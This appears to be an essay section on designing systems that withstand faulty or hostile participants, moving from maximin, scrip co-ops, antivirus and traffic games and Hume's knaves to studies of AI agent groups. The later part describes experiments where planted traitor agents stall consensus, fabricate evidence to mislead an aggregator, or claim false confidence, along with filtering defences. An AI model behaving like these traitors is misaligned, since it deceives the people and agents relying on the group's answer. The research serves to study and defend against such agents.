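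The argument for planning for the worst case is strongest when someone is looking for the weak point. Suppose an electronic safe with a million possible codes still accepts a forgotten factory code. A child who enters a code at random has a one in a million chance of opening it with the factory code, but a thief who has read the manual opens it every time. The owner would learn nothing about thieves from years of records on children playing with safes. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, maximin and Nash strategies are the same, so a player who plans for the worst gives up no expected payoff against an opponent who is also doing their best.

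### What it costs to guard against everything

The best-known attack on maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, titled *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Harsanyi argues that anyone who followed maximin could never cross a street, and he gives the example of someone in New York with two job offers. One job is dull and badly paid but in New York, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago the next day. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job.

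Harsanyi objects that maximin violates continuity, because the worst possible outcome determines the decision however unlikely it is. A maximin player at a table of ten leaves whether the error rate is 1 percent or one in a billion, but stays if it is exactly zero. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when they are about as good on average as the best available choice. The guard with three targets is an example.

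Rawls could agree with Harsanyi about the Chicago example, because anyone can look up how often planes crash. They disagree about what to do when no such figures exist. Harsanyi belonged to a school that holds that a rational person always has some estimate, however rough, and acts on it. This is a reasonable demand for an error rate at a table, which somebody could measure. It is harder to meet for the first deliberate attack on a new kind of system, because a designer's estimate may reflect little more than their mood.

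Maximin can also fail to show which option to choose, because precautions have their own worst cases. Sunstein warns that removing one danger may be very expensive, rule out possible "miracles", and create new risks of unknown size. If a new technology might either cause a catastrophe or prevent one, banning it and allowing it could both end in catastrophe, and the nuclear always/never dilemma has the same form.

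Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, argue both sides of the question for auctions and other markets. Their participants are rational, but the designer doesn't know what information they have, and so faces the same choice between planning for the worst case and planning for the likely one. The paper begins with Roger Myerson, who in the late 1970s used a computer to find the auction that earns a seller the most. In his first two runs, the two bidders' values (the most each would pay) were correlated. The best auction then earned as much as if the seller knew those values, but it relied on peculiar side bets about the other bidder's value. In the third run the values were independent and the seller earned less. That harder case led Myerson to the theory in which ordinary auctions with a minimum price are best.

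The side bets work only if the seller knows exactly how the values are correlated, whereas ordinary auctions do reasonably well under many conditions. Brooks and Du conclude that designing for the hardest cases tends to produce simple mechanisms that also work in other cases. They rate a mechanism by its *guarantee*, the lowest payoff its designer could get across everything the participants might know and every equilibrium they might play. This standard suits an institution that has to last for decades while conditions change.

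The philosopher Amanda Askell defends a similar preference for the "robustly tolerable" over the "precariously optimal". The auction with side bets is precariously optimal. But wanting a tolerable result in all conditions is a weaker demand than maximin. Suppose one mechanism always pays 1, and another pays 2 except in one unlikely case, where it pays 0.8. A maximin designer must choose the first. A designer who considers 0.8 tolerable can choose the second and nearly always get twice as much.

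Brooks and Du argue against their own approach with a harsher version of this example, in which 0 replaces 0.8. They say that even then, the second mechanism might be preferable if the bad case poorly represents the conditions it will meet. Their results on trade between two people show another weakness. Suppose a used car is worth either nothing or $3,000 to its owner, with equal probability, and $1,000 more than that to a buyer. Everyone knows that a sale would create $1,000 of value. Yet for some patterns of private information, a sale almost never takes place under any rules that both people would accept and that need no outside money. The best possible guarantee is therefore zero, so under this standard a market that never opens scores as well as a good one.

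One remedy is to exclude implausible worst cases, for example by assuming that people know at least something about the value of what they are selling. The limit t in t-immunity similarly excludes cases in which more than t people deviate. If 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of deviating, more than five deviate at once about one time in 1,900. A designer who sets t at five therefore protects the others against the worst that any five deviators could do, but not against the unlikely case of more than five.

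### Designing for hoarders and altruists

A designer who has watched a system may know what sort of odd behaviour to expect. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting the system against only those kinds of irrationality, much as engineers sometimes design for machines that crash but not for machines that may do anything. Their example is a system that runs on *scrip*, an artificial currency that members earn by doing jobs for one another and spend to have jobs done.

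The Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington, used coupons worth half an hour of babysitting each. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) recounts how many couples began saving their coupons. They went out less, which gave others fewer chances to earn coupons, so everyone saved even more. Requiring people to go out more often didn't work, but printing more coupons did. Then the co-op printed too many, most couples felt they had plenty of coupons, and nobody wanted to babysit.

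In Kash and colleagues' model, ordinary members offer to work only while they hold fewer coupons than some threshold. More coupons per member improve the system up to a critical amount, because fewer people are too poor to pay. Above that amount, no ordinary member will work. The best supply is therefore just below the critical amount, but a careful designer would set it somewhat lower in case the estimate is wrong.

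Two kinds of unusual member change how many coupons a co-op needs. Hoarders collect coupons for their own sake. Suppose a co-op of 100 families has 400 coupons, and ten families have hoarded 30 each. The other 90 families are left with 100 coupons, little more than one each, and the co-op would have to print 260 more to bring them back to four. Altruists, who work even for people who can't pay, act like extra money because other members need fewer coupons to get their jobs done. Enough altruists can make the system collapse. The remedy is to withdraw coupons or, equivalently, to raise the price of a job.

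These repairs take little effort, and they let the members keep their habits. A designer planning for the worst case might have tried to ban altruism or collusion, but Kash and colleagues find collusion almost entirely beneficial in such systems. Members who pool their coupons can still pay when one of them runs out, and they work less, which makes it easier for others to earn coupons.

But the designer has to identify the problem correctly, because a shortage and a glut of coupons both leave jobs undone, and printing more cures the shortage but makes the glut worse. The co-op can tell them apart from its records, since in a shortage many people offer to work but few can pay, and in a glut the reverse is true. Kash and colleagues show how to estimate members' habits from such observations. Their model of hoarders is cruder. It implies that the co-op should print coupons without limit, which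 they attribute to the unrealistic assumption that hoarders will keep working for coupons however common they become.

A safe equilibrium assumes that each opponent is hostile with probability ε and responds sensibly otherwise. Ganzfried suggests that a designer with good data on past behaviour replace the hostile behaviour with the observed pattern. This is less pessimistic, but it doesn't protect against behaviour missing from the data.

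How much a gap in the records matters depends on what could be missing. If members of the babysitting co-op began hoarding coupons in a new way, others might spend a few evenings at home before somebody noticed and printed more. The records might also contain no case of a parent who meant to harm a child, but noticing afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. The co-op can reasonably set its coupon supply by watching what members do and still check every family before it joins, even if no member has ever given cause for worry.

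## How deviants and defences against them change everyone else's behaviour

A babysitting co-op that checks every family before it joins may put off some parents who feel insulted and attract others who feel safer. Most of the calculations for keyholders, drivers and validators left out reactions like these and covered only what a deviant could do while everyone else carried on as before. But people often change their plans when they learn that some participants are hostile, or when they notice that a designer has guarded against such participants.

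### Neighbours who lie about a virus

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies computer owners who must each decide whether to install antivirus software. The computers form a grid, each linked to the ones directly above, below and beside it. The software costs 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach without passing through a protected one. Each owner whose unprotected computer is infected loses L.

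Let aᵢ be 1 if owner i pays for protection and 0 otherwise. Write n for the number of computers and kᵢ for the size of the unprotected cluster that i belongs to. Owner i's expected cost is

costᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × L × kᵢ/n.

A selfish owner is therefore willing to go without protection as long as the cluster has no more than n/L computers.

Suppose there are 990 computers in ten columns of 99, and the loss from an infection, L, is 10. The owners in every second column pay for protection. Each of the others belongs to a cluster of 99 and expects to lose 10 × 99/990 = 1, which is the price of protection. Nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the total cost is 990. If the owners protected every fourth row instead, no cluster would have more than 30 computers and the total cost would be about 467. But selfish owners wouldn't keep to that plan, because a protected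 owner who stopped paying would join two clusters into one of 61 and expect to lose only 0.62, saving 0.38.

Economists and computer scientists call this kind of waste the *price of anarchy*, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Moscibroda and colleagues add b malicious owners who say they are protected but aren't. Let PoB(b) be the same ratio when there are b of them, counting only the costs of the honest owners. The *price of malice* is

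PoM(b) = PoB(b)/PoB(0).

In the example, one liar between two unprotected columns joins them into a cluster of 199. The 198 honest owners in it now expect to lose 2.01 each instead of 1. Four liars can join all five unprotected columns, and then each of those owners expects to lose about 5. If nobody suspects that there are liars, the price of malice on a grid with s selfish owners grows roughly in proportion to

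1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)

until b reaches about L/2, when the liars have joined everything there is to join. The harm grows with the square of b because each new liar adds more people to the cluster and also raises the risk for everyone already in it.

### When fear makes people safer

Now suppose the owners know that there is one liar but not who, and that each of them prepares for the worst case, as a maximin player would. The old arrangement is no longer stable, because anyone in an unprotected column fears being in a cluster of 199. One arrangement that is stable has the owner in the middle of each unprotected column also pay for protection, which cuts the column into two stretches of 49. At worst, one liar can then join two stretches into a cluster of 99, which brings the expected loss back to 1.

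| | Average expected cost to an honest owner |
|---|---|
| No liars | 1.00 |
| One liar, whom nobody suspects | 1.20 |
| Four liars, whom nobody suspects | 3.03 |
| One liar, whom everybody fears | 0.80 |

The honest owners are better off with a liar they fear than with no liar. None of them expects to lose more than 1, and 392 of them expect to lose about 0.49. The arrangement still isn't 1-immune, because the liar doubles the expected loss of the 98 owners nearby.

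Moscibroda and colleagues call the possible gain the *fear factor* and prove that on a grid it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. Their theorem compares the worst equilibrium with fear to the worst one without it, whereas the table compares two particular equilibria. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it doesn't establish that the worst equilibrium with fear is ever cheaper. More fear is also not always better. If owners feared 99 liars or more, they would all buy protection, and the average cost would return to 1.

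Fear helps here because an owner who buys protection also protects the neighbours. A designer can also encourage people to protect themselves by subsidising the software, which doesn't require an enemy. At Halpern's bargaining table, by contrast, cautious people leave, so fear of one erratic person could make everyone go before that person had done anything. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), cooperation among AI agents dropped sharply once they had seen a member deceive them.

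Malicious players can also prevent a system from settling down. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two malicious owners are enough to keep selfish owners changing their minds forever, whatever the shape of the network. The two keep announcing that they have installed the software, and then that they have removed it.

### Saboteurs on the road

Drivers can also benefit when one of them is malicious. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) begins with a game in which three players can each collaborate, defect or inspect. Inspecting hurts the inspector and anyone who defects. No selfish player would inspect, but a malicious one might, and the other two would then do best to collaborate. With suitable payoffs, those two end up better off than when all three were selfish.

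Their main example is a road network. The usual trip to town follows a first road that everyone shares, one of two parallel middle roads, and a last road that everyone shares. In normal traffic each stretch takes 10 minutes, so the trip takes 30. Drivers can also take one of two bypasses, which take 20 minutes however many people use them. One replaces the first and middle stretches, and the other replaces the middle and last. In normal traffic, neither bypass saves time.

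A saboteur then gains control of a tenth of the cars and tries to delay everyone else as much as possible. These cars take the first road, both middle roads in turn, and the last road. The middle roads become slower, so some drivers switch to a bypass, which keeps each of them off one of the two shared roads. Everyone else's trip time falls to 29 minutes and 40 seconds if a road's delay grows in proportion to its traffic, and to just over 27 minutes if the delay grows with the ninth power of the traffic.

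Babaioff and colleagues call this a "windfall of malice". They define the price of malice as the relative increase in travel time per unit of hostile traffic, when there is very little hostile traffic. In this network the price is −d/9, where d is the power with which delays grow. Their definition compares the same system with and without hostile traffic. They criticise the earlier definition for comparing two worst cases that may come from different systems, and they note that under it each fearful player acts as if every malicious player were attacking them personally.

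In other networks, hostile traffic can do far more harm than good. If m identical roads run side by side and back lanes let a saboteur drive along all of them in turn, the price of malice can reach d(m − 1). With five roads and delays proportional to traffic (d = 1), the price of malice is 4, so turning 1 percent of the traffic hostile makes trips about 4 percent longer.

The windfall also depends on a short-sighted saboteur. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the saboteur doesn't foresee how other drivers will change their routes in response to the attack. A cleverer saboteur would notice that driving normally leaves everyone worse off than the attack does, because it keeps the trip at 30 minutes. A designer who promises protection against arbitrary behaviour can't assume that the saboteur will make this mistake.

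Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, found that the mere possibility of a malicious player can make the other players better off. In one example, three drivers each choose between a short route over two roads and a long route over three, and the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each has a delay of 2. If all three take their long routes, the routes overlap and each has a delay of 5. A driver who alone switched to the short route would still have a delay of 5, so this arrangement is also an equilibrium.

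Now let each driver have a small probability p of being a saboteur who drives on every road. Every road becomes a little slower on average, and the long route has one more road than the short one. This breaks the tie, so every honest driver takes the short route, and the expected delay is 2 + 4p. With p at 1 percent, it is 2.04 instead of 5. A toll of one cent on every road would break the tie just as well, so the example is weaker evidence for the benefits of malice than it looks. Gairing finds that, in the worst cases across all such games with delays that grow linearly, the price of malice rises in proportion to the expected number of malicious players.

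These windfalls show that a few deviants don't always make a system worse. But they give a designer little reason to leave a system unprotected, because each depends on a particular network and on what the deviants want or what the other agents believe about them.

### Hume's knaves

Political writers long ago proposed designing institutions for people who are worse than most. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorses their maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", someone who pursues only private interest, when designing a system of government. Hume thinks the maxim is false as a description of people but true in politics, and gives two reasons. A politician who does something shameful for a party can count on the party's approval, so honour restrains groups less than individuals. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if most members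 follow self-interest, the whole assembly acts as if none of them cared about the public.

Hume's remedy is to arrange matters so that private interest leads to public good. In Hume's day, the House of Commons could have taken over the whole government by refusing the king money until he gave up his powers. Hume explains its restraint by its members' interests. The crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and enough members hoped for one that, together with the honest members, they protected the old constitution.

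This works only on people who want an office. The conspirators who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605 did not want one, and no salary would have changed their minds. Hume's knave is selfish but entirely rational, and Hume says "we must govern him" through his self-interest. The maxim therefore supports k-resilience much more than t-immunity, which has to cover people who will break the rules at a loss to themselves.

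Part of the reasoning does carry over. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, distinguish two arguments for strict constitutions. One is that people behave as knaves unless something stops them. The other is that harm grows faster than misconduct, so a few very bad acts outweigh a lot of average behaviour and laws must be designed for the worst case. The second argument doesn't depend on why anyone misbehaves, so it applies to a deranged keyholder as well as to a corrupt minister.

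### Rules that weaken good will

The main objection to Hume's maxim is that treating people as knaves can turn them into knaves. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) argues that distrustful laws may destroy citizens' good will towards the state, an effect psychologists and economists call *crowding out*. Frey says that a constitution must still be strict enough to deter people from exploiting it.

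In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Samuel Bowles (2008) argues that Hume's approach assumes a fine or reward leaves people's other motives unchanged, so that the effects of the incentive and of good will add up. Economists can assume this without believing that everyone is selfish. Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and concluded that the assumption is usually false. Incentives strengthened ethical motives in a few of the experiments but weakened them in most.

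The best-known case comes from Haifa, Israel, where six day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents responded by arriving late twice as often. When the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents continued to arrive late at the higher rate. Bowles suggests that parents had felt obliged not to inconvenience the teachers, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

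Bowles grants that other interpretations are possible. Parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, which would explain their continued lateness without assuming any change in their morals. The fine was also evidently too small to deter them. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet and Frey found support for a model in which people keep contracts when enforcement is weak or strong, but not when it is in between. On this account, a moderate penalty may be the worst choice, because it weakens good will without deterring people.

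An experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, which Bowles describes, tests the effect of control more directly. One person, acting as an employee, decides how much to produce. Production costs the employee something and benefits a second person, the employer, so a selfish employee would produce nothing. Before the employee decides, the employer can leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was low, medium or high for different groups. Employers who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum, but employees produced less under a minimum than when they were left free.

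The minimum still protected against the worst case, because an employee who would have produced nothing now had to produce something. To get this protection, the employer gives up some of the work that well-meaning employees would have done. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many employees would otherwise produce nothing and how much damage they would do.

Crowding out can take a few rounds to appear. In rural Colombia, Cardenas and colleagues asked people who lived off a forest to play a game about overusing one, in which each player chose how many months to spend exploiting it. At first, players spent a little over three months less than would have been best for themselves, which was about half the reduction that would have been best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to one another, though they couldn't make binding promises, and their reduction grew to four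 months or more. Other groups faced inspections and a modest fine for taking too much. They complied closely for two rounds, then became increasingly selfish, and by the last three rounds they were giving up only a fifth as much income for the forest as the groups that talked.

These figures measure the players' good will, not how much forest was left. The fine also lowered the amount that a purely selfish player would take, so a group with less good will might still have left more trees standing. But the damage to motives can outlast the incentive. In another experiment that Bowles cites, people who had played under a very effective incentive contributed 26 percent less once it was removed than people who had never had one.

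### Safeguards that apply to everyone

Incentives may weaken good will because of what people infer from them. *Beyond Crowding In and Out* (2018), a discussion of Bowles's work, suggests that citizens may take an incentive to mean that the legislator and their fellow citizens don't trust them. In the experiment on control, each employer chose whether to restrict one employee, who could reasonably take it personally. A rule that covers everybody, including the people who wrote it, gives each person much less reason to feel distrusted. A missile officer, for example, has no reason to feel singled out by the two-person rule.

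This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since the Haifa centres didn't single anyone out either. A more important difference may be that a fine lets people do the forbidden act if they pay. Parents could pay and come late, but no officer can pay to launch a missile alone. The two-person rule can also be explained without accusing anyone of bad motives, because an honest person can misread an order or press the wrong key. Designers can truthfully give that explanation if they are protecting against irrational deviations, but not if they are protecting only against knaves. Still, the experiments on fines and minimum output didn't test rules of this kind, so how people react to such rules is still partly a guess.

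Frey and colleagues conclude from research in psychology that outside intervention weakens people's own motivation when they feel it as control, and strengthens it when they feel it as support. They also offer some evidence that people accept a rule more readily when they take part in deciding it. In data on Swiss cantons from 1965, 1970 and 1978, taxpayers in the cantons with the most direct democracy concealed a share of their income 7.7 percentage points below the national average, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine had no clear effect. But the cantons weren't assigned their constitutions at random, and cantons with more honest taxpayers may have been readier to let citizens decide.

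Designers have a reason to keep some protection in mixed populations even if it reduces good will, and *Prosociality Matters, But Let's Not Throw Out the Knaves Assumption* (2018) defends Hume's assumption for such populations. Part of the case comes from Bowles, who argues that people are less likely to imitate civic-minded behaviour if selfish people can exploit it. The size of the possible harm also matters. A day-care centre can tolerate a few late parents more easily than the loss of everyone's consideration for the staff. On a missile submarine, making sure that no officer can fire alone is worth some resentment among the crew.

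But crews are also part of the protection. Nobody at Bangor reported the young Marine who talked of suicide. A screening programme depends on colleagues speaking up, and they may be less willing to do so if they see it as a way to punish people. Letting crews help write the reporting rules, and treating a report as a way to get someone help, might keep them willing to report without giving anyone the power to act alone.

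## Groups of AI agents with a faulty or hostile member

Groups of AI agents need to be able to notice when a member starts behaving strangely, as missile crews can. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to read and write text, and it can also run other software and exchange messages with other agents. If one member of a group is broken, misled or hostile, the others can usually judge it only by its messages. Researchers have begun to plant such members in groups and measure the damage.

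### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents a very simple joint task. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is *valid* if all the honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

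The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 runs without any traitors, only 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of 16.

All the agents see the same proposals, so a few lines of ordinary code would succeed every time by adopting the lowest number from the first round. But Berdoz and colleagues gave the agents no such rule, and small models are bad at coming up with one on their own.

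The larger model also succeeded less often when its instructions warned that traitors might be present (59.1 percent) than when they didn't (75.4 percent), although there were no traitors in either case. Agreement took about twice as long with the warning. This comparison probably exaggerates the warning's effect, because the other instructions assured the agents that everyone was honest. Still, suspicion made the agents do worse without helping them, since they had no useful precaution to take, unlike the computer owners who could buy antivirus software.

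Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents running the larger model, so traitors made up at most a third of the group. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid result. In terms of the nuclear dilemma, the traitors caused many more failures of "always" than of "never".

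The traitors' instructions partly explain this pattern. A traitor won if the honest agents ended with different numbers or if time ran out, so stalling worked as well as making them disagree. A traitor that preferred a particular number might have tried harder to corrupt the outcome. The traitors also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is how a traitor prevents agreement among three generals.

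### Removing extreme proposals

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried a remedy from older research on fault tolerance, using a similar game with 15 honest agents and an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The traitors had instructions to pull the group towards very high or very low numbers. The honest agents often failed to agree, even when there were few enough traitors that a reliable method of reaching agreement must exist.

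The remedy is to filter the proposals before the language model sees them. Ordinary code sorts them and removes the f highest and the f lowest, where f is the number of traitors the designer wants to withstand. If f is 2 and the proposals are 1, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25 and 49, only 20, 21 and 23 remain. The filter also discards some honest proposals, but this does no harm when any number is acceptable.

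With the filter, nearly all groups agreed. The designer didn't need to know the exact number of traitors either. Anand and Pappas set f to 6 and ran ten games for each actual number of traitors:

| Actual number of traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The top row is perhaps the most useful for designers. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, because it also removed stray proposals from confused agents. A designer who adds it to guard against traitors therefore also gets some protection from ordinary mistakes.

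These traitors were easy to stop, though, because they didn't know about the filter and made the kind of extreme proposals it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer traitor could get past it by staying within the range of the honest proposals. The filter kept working even when traitors made up more than a third of the group, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the traitors were weak.

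Most work that people give to agents also has no highest and lowest answer. Code can't sort business plans or legal opinions the way it sorts numbers, so somebody has to judge which answers are good.

### One deceptive agent among seven

In a *mixture of agents*, that judge is another agent. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied groups of seven agents in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved versions, and a final agent, the aggregator, combines the improved versions into one reply. Such groups had scored better than larger single models on standard tests.

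In one of these tests, a judge compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. The group won 49.2 percent of the comparisons when all seven agents were honest. Making one of them deceptive lowered that to 37.9 percent, cancelling the whole gain from pooling models.

The damage was worse in a reading test with 500 hard multiple-choice questions. The aggregator couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. In the most severe case, Wolf and colleagues also split the passage among those agents, so that none of them had all of it:

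| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The aggregator alone, without the passage | 37.9% |
| The aggregator with six honest agents | 92.8% |
| The aggregator with five honest agents and one deceptive agent | 44.3% |

With one deviator, the group lost more than half of its correct answers, but it still did slightly better than the aggregator alone. Dividing the information had made every agent valuable and each agent's statements harder to check.

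Wolf and colleagues tested two kinds of misleading agent in groups where everyone could read the whole passage. One kind had received a wrong answer and argued for it as an honest agent would. The other knew the right answer, argued against it and could make up evidence. Both lowered accuracy, the second more than the first, so a group needs protection from misinformed members as well as dishonest ones.

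Three misleading agents did less damage in the second layer than in the first if they read the first layer's honest answers, which made their own arguments less misleading. If they ignored those answers, they did more damage in the second layer, which is closer to the aggregator. Larger aggregators were harder to fool, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters helped only a little, and accuracy still fell a lot.

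Wolf and colleagues propose defences partly inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with lotteries so that no family could control the result. These defences recovered most of the lost performance. However, they protect the aggregator from the other six agents, so the group is still vulnerable to a faulty aggregator, which writes the final reply alone.

### Letting each agent judge for itself

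Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do without an aggregator. In their method, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, every agent keeps its own answer and decides which of its neighbours to listen to. The designer chooses F, the number of unreliable neighbours that each agent should be able to withstand. The method then works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question. It then works through the problem again and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
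2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. Each agent scores every answer it receives in the same way, ignoring anything the sender claims about its own confidence.
4. Among the neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, the agent drops those with the lowest scores, up to F of them.
5. The agent revises its answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores. Its instructions are to prefer answers with high scores but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.
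6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, write sᵢⱼ for the score that agent i gives to agent j's answer, and sᵢᵢ for the score it gives to its own. The candidates for removal are

Lᵢ = {j : sᵢⱼ < sᵢᵢ},

and the agent drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are no more than F.

Suppose F is 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of the neighbours' answers score below 0.7, and the agent drops the lowest three and keeps the other three. It scores every answer again in the next round, so it can keep an answer from a neighbour that made a mistake and has since corrected it.

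Lee and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, CP-WBFT, which favours the answers whose senders report the most confidence. Most of their tests used seven agents: four running a strong model, two running a weaker one, and a traitor that always claimed to be completely confident. The last test had four strong agents and three traitors. When every agent could talk to every other, the strong agents' accuracy changed as follows over six rounds:

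| Test | Strong model | Trusting reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 school competition problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Five sets of reasoning questions | Qwen3-4B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
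| HMMT 2025, a harder contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Trusting reported confidence did severe damage, because a lying agent can report any level of confidence. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage. Yet in four of the six tests, the strong agents were slightly less accurate after the conversation than before it, so they would have done better to ignore the group. GPT-5.6 Sol, by far the most recent of these models, had solved every contest problem before the conversation.

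Conversation can still help weaker agents. On the 500 mathematics problems, the weak model's accuracy rose from 42 to 55 percent. But conversation takes many more model calls, because every agent calls its model once at the start and twice in each round. Seven agents talking for six rounds make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent just answers the question.

The tests favored Self-Anchored Consensus over its rival because the traitor's answer was a weak model's reply to an unrelated question. An agent that works through the problem itself should easily reject such an answer, while a method that trusts reported confidence accepts it. Wolf and colleagues' deceptive agents, which argued for plausible wrong answers, would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues also note that they tested only one kind of attack, in networks of seven or nine agents.

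### Who needs to talk to whom

Self-Anchored Consensus also needs enough connections between agents. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. Lee and colleagues assume that each reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, and they require the network to be (F + 1)-robust.

For example, suppose two teams of ten agents work on a problem, and each agent talks to all its teammates and to one member of the other team. Each agent has ten neighbours, but just one is on the other team, so the network is only 1-robust and F has to be 0. With F set to 1, every agent might drop its only contact in the other team, and the teams could then settle on different answers.

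In an (F + 1)-robust network, every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so it still hears from at least one after dropping F of them. The network also can't split into isolated parts when agents drop these neighbours. If all n agents talk to one another, the network is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up, so seven agents can use F = 3.

Byzantine agreement without signatures allows only two traitors among seven. This doesn't conflict with the limit for Self-Anchored Consensus, which guarantees less. It guarantees only that a reliable agent never keeps an answer which it scores lower than every reliable agent's answer. The honest agents may still end up with different answers, or with the same wrong one. The guarantee is of little use if the agent can't tell good answers from bad ones. Lee and colleagues mention an overconfident agent that gives its own wrong answer a high score and drops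 neighbours who are right.

### Mistakes that models share

Checking another agent's work helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake. Redundant processors in an aircraft usually fail at different times, but copies of one language model have learned the same things from the same text. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics, reports that one model with the same instructions keeps making the same systematic mistakes, even though its wording varies randomly. Telling the copies to use different strategies didn't fix this.

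A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a vote. If N voters' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0, this is N, and with ρ = 1, it is a single voter. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. Adding more voters hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case.

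Using different models gives limited protection because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In more than half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

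This is a common-cause failure, like a software bug that makes identical machines all fail together. A group of nine designed to tolerate two wrong members has no protection on items where all nine are wrong. A vote can also overrule the members who are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

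Running independently written programs was a sensible remedy for computers, but different language models are less independent than such programs are supposed to be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or basic design, which supports mixing developers. But it also reports that mistakes are more similar among more accurate models, so the benefit of mixing may shrink as models improve.

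Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what mixing achieves. They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Across 15 models, choosing a partner from a different family of models lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. The following table applies the formula to two models with equal error rates:

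| Each model accepts | Both accept, if ρ = 0.36 | Both accept, if ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 10% of false claims | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Halving the models' error rates helps far more than halving the correlation between their errors. The measured gain from mixing model families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another type, the shares were 8.4 and 8.9 percent. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one that merely comes from a different family.

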